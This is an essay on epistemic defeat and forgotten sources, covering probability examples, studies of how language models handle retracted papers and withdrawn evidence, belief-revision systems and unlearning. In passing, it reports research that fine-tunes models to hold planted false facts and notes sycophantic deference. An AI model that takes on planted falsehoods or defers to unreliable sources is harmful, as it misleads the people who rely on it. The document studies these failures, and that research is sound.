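Feldman objects that Harman overlooks another possibility, that people often acquire a new justification after losing the original one. This can come from knowing that they are generally right about such things, as with Sally and broccoli. Feldman no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he was usually right about prominent politicians and nobody had recently corrected him. But if he believed it would be sunny on the day of a family picnic, with no forecast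 and no record of being right about such things, his belief would be unjustified.

On this view, Brown is plausibly justified because most of what she remembers about history is true, whatever book it came from. Her discovery affects that justification only if it gives her reason to think her memories of history are less accurate than she supposed. If she remembers relying on *United States History* for a whole year at school, the discovery should make her somewhat less confident about all of those memories. If she has no idea that she ever read it, learning that it is a bad textbook gives her no reason to be less confident.

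### Does the believer have to make the connection?

Harman's rule requires people to have a view about their own reasons. Scott Sturgeon argues that all undercutting works this way, whereas John Pollock holds that an undercutting defeater only has to attack the connection between a reason and the claim it supports. Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives the example of a pollster who asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote. 87 percent say they will vote Republican, so the pollster concludes that about 87 percent of all Texans will. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin, so the answers no longer support the conclusion.

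Sturgeon's main counterexample is a person who tastes milk to check whether it has gone off. McGrath (2021) simplifies the case in *Undercutting Defeat*. The taster thinks she judges milk by taste alone, but she actually judges it by smell alone. She decides that the milk is fine, and then someone wrongly convinces her that she is hallucinating smells. She now has reason to think that her experience of the smell doesn't show that the milk is fine, so on Pollock's account she has an undercutting defeater. But it seems reasonable for her to keep her belief, because she doesn't think it has anything to do with smell.

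Sturgeon concludes that the bad news has to be combined with a belief about what one's own belief is based on. Suppose a person believes a claim $P$ and also believes that a source $S$ is untrustworthy about it. On Sturgeon's view,

$$\text{the news about } S \text{ undercuts } P \iff \text{the person believes that her belief in } P \text{ is based on } S$$

A rebutting defeater, such as a bench test in which the bolt shears below 85, needs no such belief.

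On this view, the publisher's announcement doesn't undercut the engineer's belief, because she doesn't think the figure came from the handbook. But it could undercut the belief of her colleague, who picked up the same figure from a prank post and wrongly assumes it came from the handbook. He should then doubt the figure because of errors in a book he never used. People who guess their sources can miss a warning that applies to them or respond to one that doesn't.

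Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects both Sturgeon's criticism of Pollock and the claim that rebutting and undercutting defeaters work differently. As McGrath explains the argument, suppose one source supports a claim and another supports its denial equally strongly. If the two cancel out only when the person also believes they are equally strong, then rebutting defeat requires beliefs about one's reasons too. If they cancel out without that belief, it isn't clear why undercutting defeat should require such beliefs.

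Casullo also doubts that merely having a belief about one's source can make much difference, since what matters is whether that belief is justified. This seems right in the colleague's case. If he assumes his figure came from the handbook only because he dislikes the publisher, the announcement gives him no good reason to doubt the figure.

Giacomo Melis agrees with Sturgeon that the two kinds of defeater differ. In *Understanding Undermining Defeat* (2014), Melis argues that undercutting defeaters make people reflect on how they formed a belief, while rebutting defeaters needn't. Melis adds that the problem may lie in the particular process that led to the belief rather than in the source. In an example from *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (2016), a person seems to have proved a theorem, then learns from a logician that the proof contains a mistake. The person can still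 trust proofs in general.

This addition matters for people who have forgotten their sources, because they usually still know they are relying on memory. If the engineer learns that she often swaps the digits of numbers she memorised long ago, she has a reason to doubt 85 even though she can't name the handbook.

McGrath proposes a compromise between Pollock and Sturgeon. The pollster inferred the conclusion from what respondents said. Learning about the coin flips makes that inference inappropriate, whether or not the pollster has any beliefs about how the conclusion was formed. The milk taster's belief came directly from an experience, not from an inference. In such cases, McGrath thinks a person loses justification only if she has reason to think her own belief has an unreliable basis. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat and regards it as a third kind of defeat, because it doesn't depend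 on what the belief is really based on.

The compromise suggests that Sturgeon is right about forgotten sources, even if he is wrong about the pollster. When the engineer first read the handbook, she may have inferred the torque from the fact that a reputable book gave it as 85. She has since forgotten that the book gave this figure, so she no longer relies on that inference. The announcement can then affect her belief only if she has some reason to connect the two.

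### What the missing records cost

An example with invented numbers shows what a person loses when she can't make this connection. She remembers 1,000 facts and is 95 percent confident in each. She then learns that 20 of them came from a source that is right only half the time. She has no new information about the other 980, which are right 95 percent of the time.

If she has a record of her sources, she can lower her confidence in those 20 facts to 50 percent and leave the rest alone. Without records, she might still know roughly how much she learned from the bad source, perhaps because she remembers using it for one short course. Each fact then has a 2 percent chance of having come from it, so her confidence in every fact should fall to

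$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.941$$

or 94.1 percent.

She can do better if she knows which topic the source covered. Suppose that all 20 facts are about bolts and that she remembers 50 facts about bolts. The bad source then supplied 40 percent of that group, and her confidence in each fact in the group should be

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

while her other 950 facts stay at 95 percent.

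| | Full records | Topic only | No records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 20 facts from the bad source | 50% | 77% | 94.1% |
| Confidence in the 30 other facts about bolts | 95% | 77% | 94.1% |
| Confidence in the remaining 950 facts | 95% | 95% | 94.1% |
| Average confidence | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Errors she can expect to find by checking 20 of her least trusted facts | 10 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

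Her average confidence is 94.1 percent in all three cases, and about 941 of the 1,000 facts are true. She is also perfectly calibrated in all three. Without records, however, she is equally confident in every fact, so she can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. If she has time to check only 20 facts, she would find about ten errors using full records, but only about one by picking facts at random.

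This also makes it harder to decide what to rely on. Suppose she uses a fact only when she is at least 90 percent confident in it. With full records, she would stop using the 20 suspect facts. Without those records, she would be equally confident in all 1,000 facts, so no standard would let her drop only the suspect ones. At 90 percent, she would go on using all of them, including about ten false ones from the bad source. At 94.5 percent, she would stop using all of them, including about 931 true ones from good sources.

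The example also suggests an answer to Frise's dilemma. If Brown and her twin each know that a small share of their beliefs about history came from *United States History*, but not which ones, both should become slightly less confident in all their beliefs about history, because they have the same information. Forgetting does protect the claims from the bad book, as Frise objects, but it also makes Brown less confident in claims from good ones, so her ignorance is not an overall advantage. This answer doesn't help preservationism much, though, because it depends on what Brown now knows about her memory and not on the justification she had years ago.

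The fall to 94.1 percent also assumes that the original 95 percent didn't allow for the bad source. Suppose instead that she had tested a large random sample of all her facts and found that 95 percent were true. Her estimate would then already include the bad source's errors, and without records she should stay 95 percent confident in each fact. With records, she should lower the 20 suspect facts to 50 percent and raise the others to about 95.9 percent. The records would again help her separate good facts from bad ones without changing her average.

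Harman would object that people can't revise their beliefs by calculating probabilities. Millgram explains that the method Harman considers may require $2^n$ additions to update one of $n$ beliefs, which is impossible for 1,000 beliefs. But Millgram replies that most beliefs affect each other only through a few others, so much shorter calculations are often enough. For example, his beliefs about his corner grocery are relevant to his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there and assumes it is a genuine copy of *The New York Times*. This shortcut depends on knowing which beliefs are connected. If he forgot that he had learned about East Asia from that newspaper, he could find out that the grocer sold forgeries and not realise that he should reconsider what he believes about East Asian politics.

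A second source can make up for much of the loss if it is independent of the first. Suppose another source confirms one of the facts, and that this source correctly judges whether such claims are true 95 percent of the time. It is then 19 times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = \text{old odds} \times 19$$

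With full records, a fact from the bad source starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, and the confirmation raises it to 95 percent, or 19 to 1. Without records, the same fact starts at 94.1 percent and rises to about 99.7 percent. The missing record made her 44 percentage points too confident before the confirmation and less than five points too confident after it.

If the second source copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so her confidence should stay at 50 percent. If there is an even chance that it copied the claim, her confidence should rise only to 65 percent. To know how much a confirmation should raise her confidence, she needs to know where both sources got the claim. If the engineer remembers seeing 85 in three places but has forgotten which ones, she can't tell whether three people tested the bolt or two of them copied the handbook.

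## What do language models do when a source is discredited?

News that a source is bad can reach a language model at different times. The training text may contain both a paper and its retraction. A user may supply evidence in a conversation and then withdraw it. Or the model may learn a torque figure from an engineer's handbook during training, and someone may tell it later that nobody checked the handbook's tables. Researchers have studied the first two cases in some detail but have barely studied the third.

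### Retractions in the training text

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models with no web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The test favoured the models, because the papers had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B still identified only 18 percent of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent.

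The models mostly recognised the same papers. All three identified 14 of the retracted papers, when fewer than one such agreement would be expected by chance, and all three missed 125. They had evidently learned something about these 14 retractions from partly overlapping training data.

Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it usually gave a wrong or vague reason. Gemma identified a retracted paper on superconductivity, but its output attributed the retraction to problems reproducing the data and to fabrication of some of it. According to the journal's notice, the materials, measurements and data processing had been misreported. The model seems to have stored the fact that the paper had problems and filled in a typical reason, much as people fill in a plausible source.

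False alarms were very rare. Thelwall also tested 34,070 sound papers, and the models wrongly called a paper retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers based on titles and abstracts. Some false alarms included an invented retraction notice with a journal and volume number. The models probably weren't judging the papers' quality, because when Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors, they reported some in most of the sound papers. An answer from one of these models that a paper was retracted was therefore good evidence of a retraction, but an answer that a paper was sound was very weak evidence that it was.

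The prompt may have caused the test to underestimate what the models had stored about retractions. It told them to answer the question "from its title and abstract", and many replied only that the text provided didn't mention a retraction, as a person following that instruction literally would. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that never stored the retraction from one that stored it but didn't use it.

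In an earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate the quality of 217 papers, without mentioning retractions. Most of the papers had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or were under suspicion. ChatGPT wrote 30 reports on each paper, and none of the 6,510 mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73 percent of the papers, the average rating fell between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

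The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. That isn't always a mistake, because a retraction removes one study's support for a claim and other studies may still support it. But the model also endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of this species was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

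The model expressed doubt every time for five claims, three about Covid-19 and two about other health topics. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on a lot of text about these topics or that OpenAI may have added safeguards. The first explanation would fit the experiments in *Negation Neglect*, where models learned a direct denial of a claim much better than a warning attached to the document. Many people have written that ivermectin doesn't cure Covid-19, but probably few have written that *Acinonyx kurteni* never existed.

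Chatbots may be more likely to label a sound paper as retracted if its author has had other papers retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots that Konradin Metze and colleagues published in October 2025. The test included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 of his sound papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers, but only about 4.5 percent of the papers by his namesakes.

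The chatbots had apparently learned that Boldt's work was suspect without learning which papers journals had retracted. Someone who doesn't know which ones were retracted should be less confident in all of Boldt's papers, but the chatbots went further and said that particular sound papers had been retracted.

### Does searching help?

A system with web access could look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but in 2025 many didn't. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace,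 ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't do this for any paper. SciSpace included a retracted paper without a warning in its overviews of eight of the 15 topics.

The standard was strict, since all five answers had to be right and the researchers counted vague words like "controversial" as wrong. But MIT Technology Review got similar results when it asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an excerpt on beSpacific, Consensus cited 18 of the papers without mentioning the retraction, Ai2 ScholarQA cited 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. Some of the companies have since improved their retraction data.

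Results also vary a lot between tests. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay asked various tools about one well-known retracted paper on mentoring in science. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction this time, as did the "Deep Research" modes of several general chatbots. SciSpace and scite's assistant summarised the paper without a warning.

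Publishers contribute to the problem by labelling retractions inconsistently. An article in the AI Incident Database explains that publishers may mark a paper with "correction", "erratum" or "expression of concern", that unmarked copies remain on other websites, and that most academic search engines don't check a retraction database for each query. A search can therefore return a paper without showing that it has been discredited.

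A system may also search only to confirm what it remembers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports on a study in which agents solved many questions from an older benchmark in a few steps, which suggested that they were confirming remembered answers. They needed far more rounds of searching for questions about recent events. An agent that has stored 85 as a fact may look for a page that agrees, stop there, and never find the publisher's notice.

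### Restoring a fact without its consequences

The studies of retracted papers test models by asking them about a paper or a claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that this can miss some of a false document's influence. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and in direct tests the models then preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. But the false capital had much less influence in a game where a fixed program picked a capital from eight cards, using only the models' answers to yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

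Further training on true statements produced the opposite mismatch. The models again named the right capitals in direct tests, but their decisions in the game did not recover, so an auditor who asked only for the capital of France would conclude that the correction had worked.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over various offences and charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. When asked for summaries or briefings about the fires, the model included claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. It included these claims even in answers that left out the inflated number.

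This resembles the continued influence effect in people, who may remember a correction but still use the false report to explain what happened. The cause may differ, since the program in the capitals game did the reasoning and the model only answered questions. In both cases, though, a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the false information has lost its effect.

### Withdrawing evidence during a conversation

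Within a conversation, models often make the opposite mistake of giving up too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B also has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again.

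The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the other version of the task, the candidate who loses priority doesn't have the highest score, so the answer should change. If $E_0$ is the original evidence and $R$ is the part the user withdraws, the model should answer from

$$E_1 = E_0 \setminus R$$

Withdrawing $R$ is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support $R$ gave the conclusion and leaves any independent support in place, without asserting that $R$ is false, let alone that the conclusion is false.

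All ten models answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should stay the same. They often treated the withdrawal as a reason to pick someone else, so the first figure alone overstates how well they revise their answers.

Park and colleagues repeated the test with existing sets of questions about short stories (bAbI) and logical rules (FOLIO and ProofWriter). They also let the models reason briefly before giving the second answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal.

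| Task | Should stay, no reasoning | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, no reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Reasoning helped most when the answer should stay the same, presumably because it let the models consider the remaining evidence. Even with reasoning, some models treated a candidate as no longer eligible after the user withdrew that candidate's priority, and compared only the other two. The low scores on the logic tasks also partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since the models had answered only 63.1 percent of FOLIO and 52.7 percent of ProofWriter correctly before any withdrawal.

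Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on similar examples worked far better, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy in these cases on the candidate task from 17.1 to 99.8 percent. But fine-tuning five models on the candidate task improved accuracy in the same kind of case on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average. The models may have learned how to do one task rather than how to reconsider evidence.

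The ten models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and they differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, kept the right answer on the candidate task 91.1 percent of the time without extra training. The results are therefore better evidence of a common kind of mistake than of how often current systems make it.

### When the prompt gives a source's record

A user can also tell a model how reliable a source is at the moment the source makes a claim. It's possible to calculate how much this should matter. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint that somebody thought the answer was, say, C. Suppose the source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It then suggests C with probability $r$ if C is right, and with probability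 $(1-r)/3$ if C is wrong. Bayes' rule says that the hint should change the log-odds of C by

$$\Delta = \log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A source that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than guessing, so its hint should make no difference. A hint from a less accurate source should make C less likely, and a hint from a source that is never right should rule C out.

Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0 percent of the time. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased the shift by 5.89 in log-odds, but increased it by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was about 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50 to about 61 percent. A hint from the user's dog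 produced a shift of at least 2, enough to raise it from 50 to at least 88 percent.

The models moved away from C when a professor said the answer was not C, so they could respond to a direct denial. They also trusted a malicious source less than they trusted a dog, so the description of the source had some effect. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. Qwen and Gemma mainly failed to use the source's record, since the prompt gave it to them.

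Frontier models take better account of a source's reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four models would otherwise answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. All four adopted the wrong answer more often when the source was described as more accurate. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

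However, a model that resists unsupported claims may also resist good ones. In a comparison that included questions the models initially got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5. But it also followed sources described as trustworthy just 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Telling models to defer less to users also made them less likely to follow trustworthy sources. If such a model kept its torque figure after being told about the handbook, this might show only that it rarely changes its answers.

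A system can also lose track of sources when it condenses a conversation into notes for later use. This can happen within a single project, without any change to the model's weights. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested agents that store memories this way and found that condensing could turn a tentative remark into a confident statement with no source. The agents then acted on how confident the wording was, regardless of the source. In the worst case, an agent wrongly granted 72 percent of requests when the note had no "unverified" tag, and still wrongly granted 52 percent when it had one.

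### When the model learned from the bad source in training

Models that handle withdrawn evidence well might still fail with the handbook. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the user quotes the statement that B has priority, which stays in the conversation, so the model can find it, ignore it and look at the scores. When someone tells a model that a handbook it was trained on is unreliable, the handbook is not in the prompt. The model would have to work out which of its stored facts came from the handbook, and ordinary training gives it little help with that.

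In the nearest existing experiment, Slocum and colleagues took the model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, and others like it, and told them "You were just finetuned on something false", without naming a source. They also asked the models to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely reduced belief in the planted facts, but it greatly reduced belief in facts given only in a prompt. More reasoning didn't help either. One model noted that 350 °F was the usual advice but still decided on 450 °F.

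Like Frise's higher-order defeater, this message casts doubt on recently learned facts wherever they came from, so the model doesn't have to remember a source to apply it. That makes the result discouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen with a named source. The message didn't identify the false fact, and nothing in particular pointed to baking temperatures. The documents also came in many forms, including textbooks and news articles, rather than from one publisher the model could learn to discount.

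Training can also change the contrast between prompts and weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain responses, to make models accept facts placed in a prompt. Models from three families then accepted between 74 and 100 percent of facts from outside the main training set without citing the prompt. A model can therefore treat a fact as its own knowledge even when the fact is in its prompt.

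In other experiments, the model learned during training how reliable each named source was. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots. Examples of the chatbots' behaviour matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. When a chatbot had no such examples in training, the fine-tuned models followed the more reliable outlet's description of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect with random tags in place of outlets. Neither experiment tested whether a model that had already accepted a source's claims would give them up after learning that the source was unreliable.

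### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested this directly. To test it, a researcher could invent two publishers, say Alder and Birch, that print reference books about fictional machine parts. Some figures would appear only in Alder's books, some only in Birch's and some in both, with each publisher reporting its own measurements. Every document would name its publisher. The researcher would train a model on all the books in random order, because a model that read Alder's books first might be able to tell the two groups of figures apart by when it learned them. A second model would learn the same figures with the publishers swapped, in case one set was easier to remember.

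The researcher would first measure the model's confidence in each figure by asking for it many times. Then, in a new conversation, the model would read that Alder made up its figures, with no mention of any particular part, and the researcher would measure its confidence again. If $A$ and $B$ are the average confidence in figures found only in Alder's and only in Birch's books, the result is

$$D = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}})$$

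If confidence falls from 90 to 40 percent for Alder's figures and from 90 to 85 for Birch's, $D$ is 45 points, and the model has mostly revised the right facts. If both fall to 70, $D$ is zero, and the model has only become more doubtful in general. Confidence in the figures that both publishers measured should stay fairly high, since Birch still supports them. A model that rejects those too makes the same mistake as the ones that rejected candidate B.

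If the model's answers don't change, it may have failed to connect the news about Alder with the facts it learned from Alder, or it may have made the connection and kept the facts anyway. The researcher could tell which by asking again and reminding the model that a particular figure came from Alder.

| Explanation | After the news alone | After the news and a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| The model can use a record of its source | Alder's figures fall | Alder's figures fall |
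| The model has lost the source | Nothing falls | Alder's figures fall |
| The model keeps facts despite knowing their source is bad | Nothing falls | Nothing falls |

A model might also accept any reminder of a figure's source, true or not. To test this, the researcher could falsely attribute some of Birch's figures to Alder. A model with its own usable record of the sources should keep those figures, but one that depends entirely on the prompt will reject them as readily as Alder's. As another control, the researcher could tell the model that an unrelated third publisher made up its figures. This shouldn't affect any of the answers.

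The experiment would be most informative if it compared models trained in several ways. If a model must be able to name a source before it can act on news that the source is discredited, training it to cite, as Huang and colleagues' Active Indexing does, should make $D$ much larger. If $D$ is positive even for figures whose publisher the model can't name, its weights hold some information about the source that it can use but can't report.

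Instead of reporting Alder's fraud in a prompt, the researcher could train the model further on articles that describe the fraud but don't mention Alder's figures. This would be closer to what happens when developers update a model after a scandal. It would probably also be a harder test, because training on one fact often fails to change others that depend on it. The model might then answer every question about the fraud correctly but still use Alder's figures.

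## What would let a system withdraw what it learned from a bad source?

A system can withdraw what it learned from a bad source if it keeps a record of which claims depend on that source. Computer scientists have been building programs that keep such records since the 1970s. An ordinary language model keeps no such record, so its developer has to undo part of the training or set up a record in advance.

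### A program that stores its reasons

In 1979 Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that stores claims with the reasons for them. Another program does the reasoning, and the truth maintenance system works out which claims still have support whenever someone adds or removes a reason. In his 1992 reply to Gärdenfors, Doyle writes a reason as $(I, O, c)$, which means that the system must accept the claim $c$ if it accepts every claim in the list $I$ and none in the list $O$.

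The list $O$ makes it easy to represent a discredited source. Suppose the engineer's handbook also gives a torque of 40 for a bracket bolt. The reason for accepting that figure could be

$$(\{\text{handbook gives 40}\},\ \{\text{handbook withdrawn}\},\ \text{bracket bolt takes 40})$$

The system accepts the figure of 40 until someone records that the publisher has withdrawn the handbook. The reason for accepting it then no longer applies, so the system treats the figure as unsupported, but not as wrong. This is how an undercutting defeater should work.

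Suppose the figure of 85 for the flange bolt has a similar reason and a second one, a bench test that someone ran without using the handbook. The system has also worked out from the bracket bolt's torque that a small wrench is strong enough for that bolt.

| Claim | Reasons on record | After the handbook's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The flange bolt takes 85 | Handbook, bench test | Stays |
| The bracket bolt takes 40 | Handbook | Goes |
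| A small wrench is strong enough for the bracket bolt | The bracket bolt takes 40 | Goes |

The claim about the wrench didn't mention the handbook, but the system drops it because it depended on a figure that did. If the publisher later announces that the withdrawal was a mistake, the system restores both claims, because the reasons for them are still on record.

Doyle also requires that each accepted claim have a non-circular argument. Suppose the handbook cites a catalogue for the figure of 40, and the catalogue cites the handbook. If the system only checked that every claim had some reason, it could keep accepting both claims indefinitely because each supports the other.

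The system depends on people to enter the right reasons, because it treats claims as labels without interpreting them. If the "bench test" was really a figure somebody copied from the handbook, and nobody recorded that, the system will wrongly keep 85.

### Revising beliefs without reasons

The AGM theory of belief revision describes how beliefs should change but keeps no record of the reasons for them. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. It allows three operations: adding a sentence, removing one, and adding one while removing whatever contradicts it.

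In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors (1992) gives a faulty measuring instrument as an example of when to remove beliefs. But the removal operation applies to a claim, not to a source, so someone must first work out which beliefs came from the instrument.

There are usually several ways to remove a claim, because other beliefs may imply it. In the theory, the choice between them depends on epistemic entrenchment, Gärdenfors's ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly a person should give them up. Gärdenfors thought that this ranking could serve much of the purpose of recorded reasons. In an example that Doyle discusses, a person believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then gives up the belief about the rain. Whether she should still believe that he is wearing the hat depends on which of two other beliefs is more entrenched: that he wears it even when it isn't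 raining, or that he wears it only when it is.

Gärdenfors considered defining one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. Doyle objected that this fails when a belief has two independent reasons. If the engineer gives up either the handbook or the bench test, the other still supports 85, so the definition counts neither as a reason. Training data attribution has the same problem when it removes one document at a time.

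The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes a case in which the theory handles a discredited source badly. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but the theory implies that the reader should again believe she had both a son and a daughter.

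This happens because the reader's original beliefs included everything that followed from them, such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Under the theory, the reader keeps as many beliefs as possible, so she keeps this one, although she held it only because of the novel. When she then learns that Cleopatra had a child, she again concludes that Cleopatra had a son.

Later versions of the theory avoid this by separating the beliefs a person holds in their own right from those that merely follow from them. If a basic belief goes, anything that depended only on it goes too. Two people can then have the same beliefs but revise them differently. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes the second only because he expects Smith to vote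 with her party. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

Gärdenfors rejected recorded reasons because he thought they required too many resources, but Doyle's comparison suggests that they require no more than a ranking. With simple reasons, which have nothing in the list $O$, the time to update the beliefs grows at worst with the cube of the number of claims involved. With reasons like the one about the bracket bolt, it can grow exponentially. But revising beliefs with a ranking can also take exponential time, even if the ranking never changes. Doyle thinks recorded reasons are the most practical way to implement either approach. The records are also useful because a program with stored inferences doesn't have to make them again, as *An Assumption-Based TMS* points out.

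### Removing a source from a trained model

The most direct way to remove the handbook's influence from a language model is to delete the handbook from the training text and retrain the model. In the toy example with a single weight, this would lower the weight from 0.72 to 0.19, the value that the forum posts alone would produce.

To retrain a model without the handbook, a developer needs the complete training text and a way to find every copy of the handbook in it. The developer also has to pay for another full training run each time a source turns out to be bad. Leaving the handbook out of the next model costs little extra, but people will keep using the current one in the meantime.

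Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights. The simplest reverses the training step, so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely instead of more likely. In the toy example, each reverse step is

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(1-w)$$

About eleven of these steps lower the weight from 0.72 to 0.19, but the method doesn't indicate that 0.19 is the right place to stop. After fourteen steps, the weight is below its starting value of zero, and the model has also lost what it learned from the forum posts. To stop in the right place, the developer would need to know what the remaining documents support, which is what retraining is meant to determine.

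Researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They train a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and check whether a statistical test can distinguish it from a model trained only on the rest. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, with 5 percent of the data to be forgotten. They report that NPO, one of the best existing methods, made the model worse at other questions, including those about authors it should have remembered. Other methods either failed to remove the facts or did much more damage.

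### When other documents teach the same fact

The writers described in TOFU are invented, so each fact about them has only one source. Real facts often appear in many documents, and *DUSK (2025)* is a benchmark for unlearning in that case. Each of its documents contains some facts that appear nowhere else and some that other documents share. After unlearning one document, a model should lose the facts found only there but keep all the facts in the other documents, including the shared ones.

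This standard is right if, for example, an author asks a developer to remove a book. It doesn't always suit a discredited source, because a fact can appear in many documents without independent support.

| Other documents that give 85 | Effect of removing only the handbook | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model loses the figure | The model loses the figure |
| Reports of independent tests | The model keeps the figure | The model keeps the figure |
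| Pages that copied the handbook | The model keeps the figure | The model loses the figure |

DUSK counts a figure as shared knowledge even if 100 web pages copied it from the handbook, so a model that kept the figure would pass. Even perfect retraining without the handbook would leave the figure in the model unless the developer knew which pages were copies and removed them too.

A developer can instead remove a claim wherever it appears. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models? (2026)* introduces a benchmark for this that includes 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The papers are part of Dolma, a public collection of training text, and journals retracted them after 2024. Removing the claim deals with the copies, but it can also remove a claim that other studies support. The model should keep such a claim, much as Doyle's system keeps the figure that a bench test also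 supports.

### Correcting one fact at a time

Editing methods change a particular fact in the weights, for example by making the model answer 70 instead of 85. To use them, a developer has to know which fact is wrong and what the right answer is. If the publisher announces that nobody checked the torque tables, the developer knows neither. Editing therefore suits a rebutting defeater, such as a new bench test, better than an undercutting one, such as the publisher's announcement.

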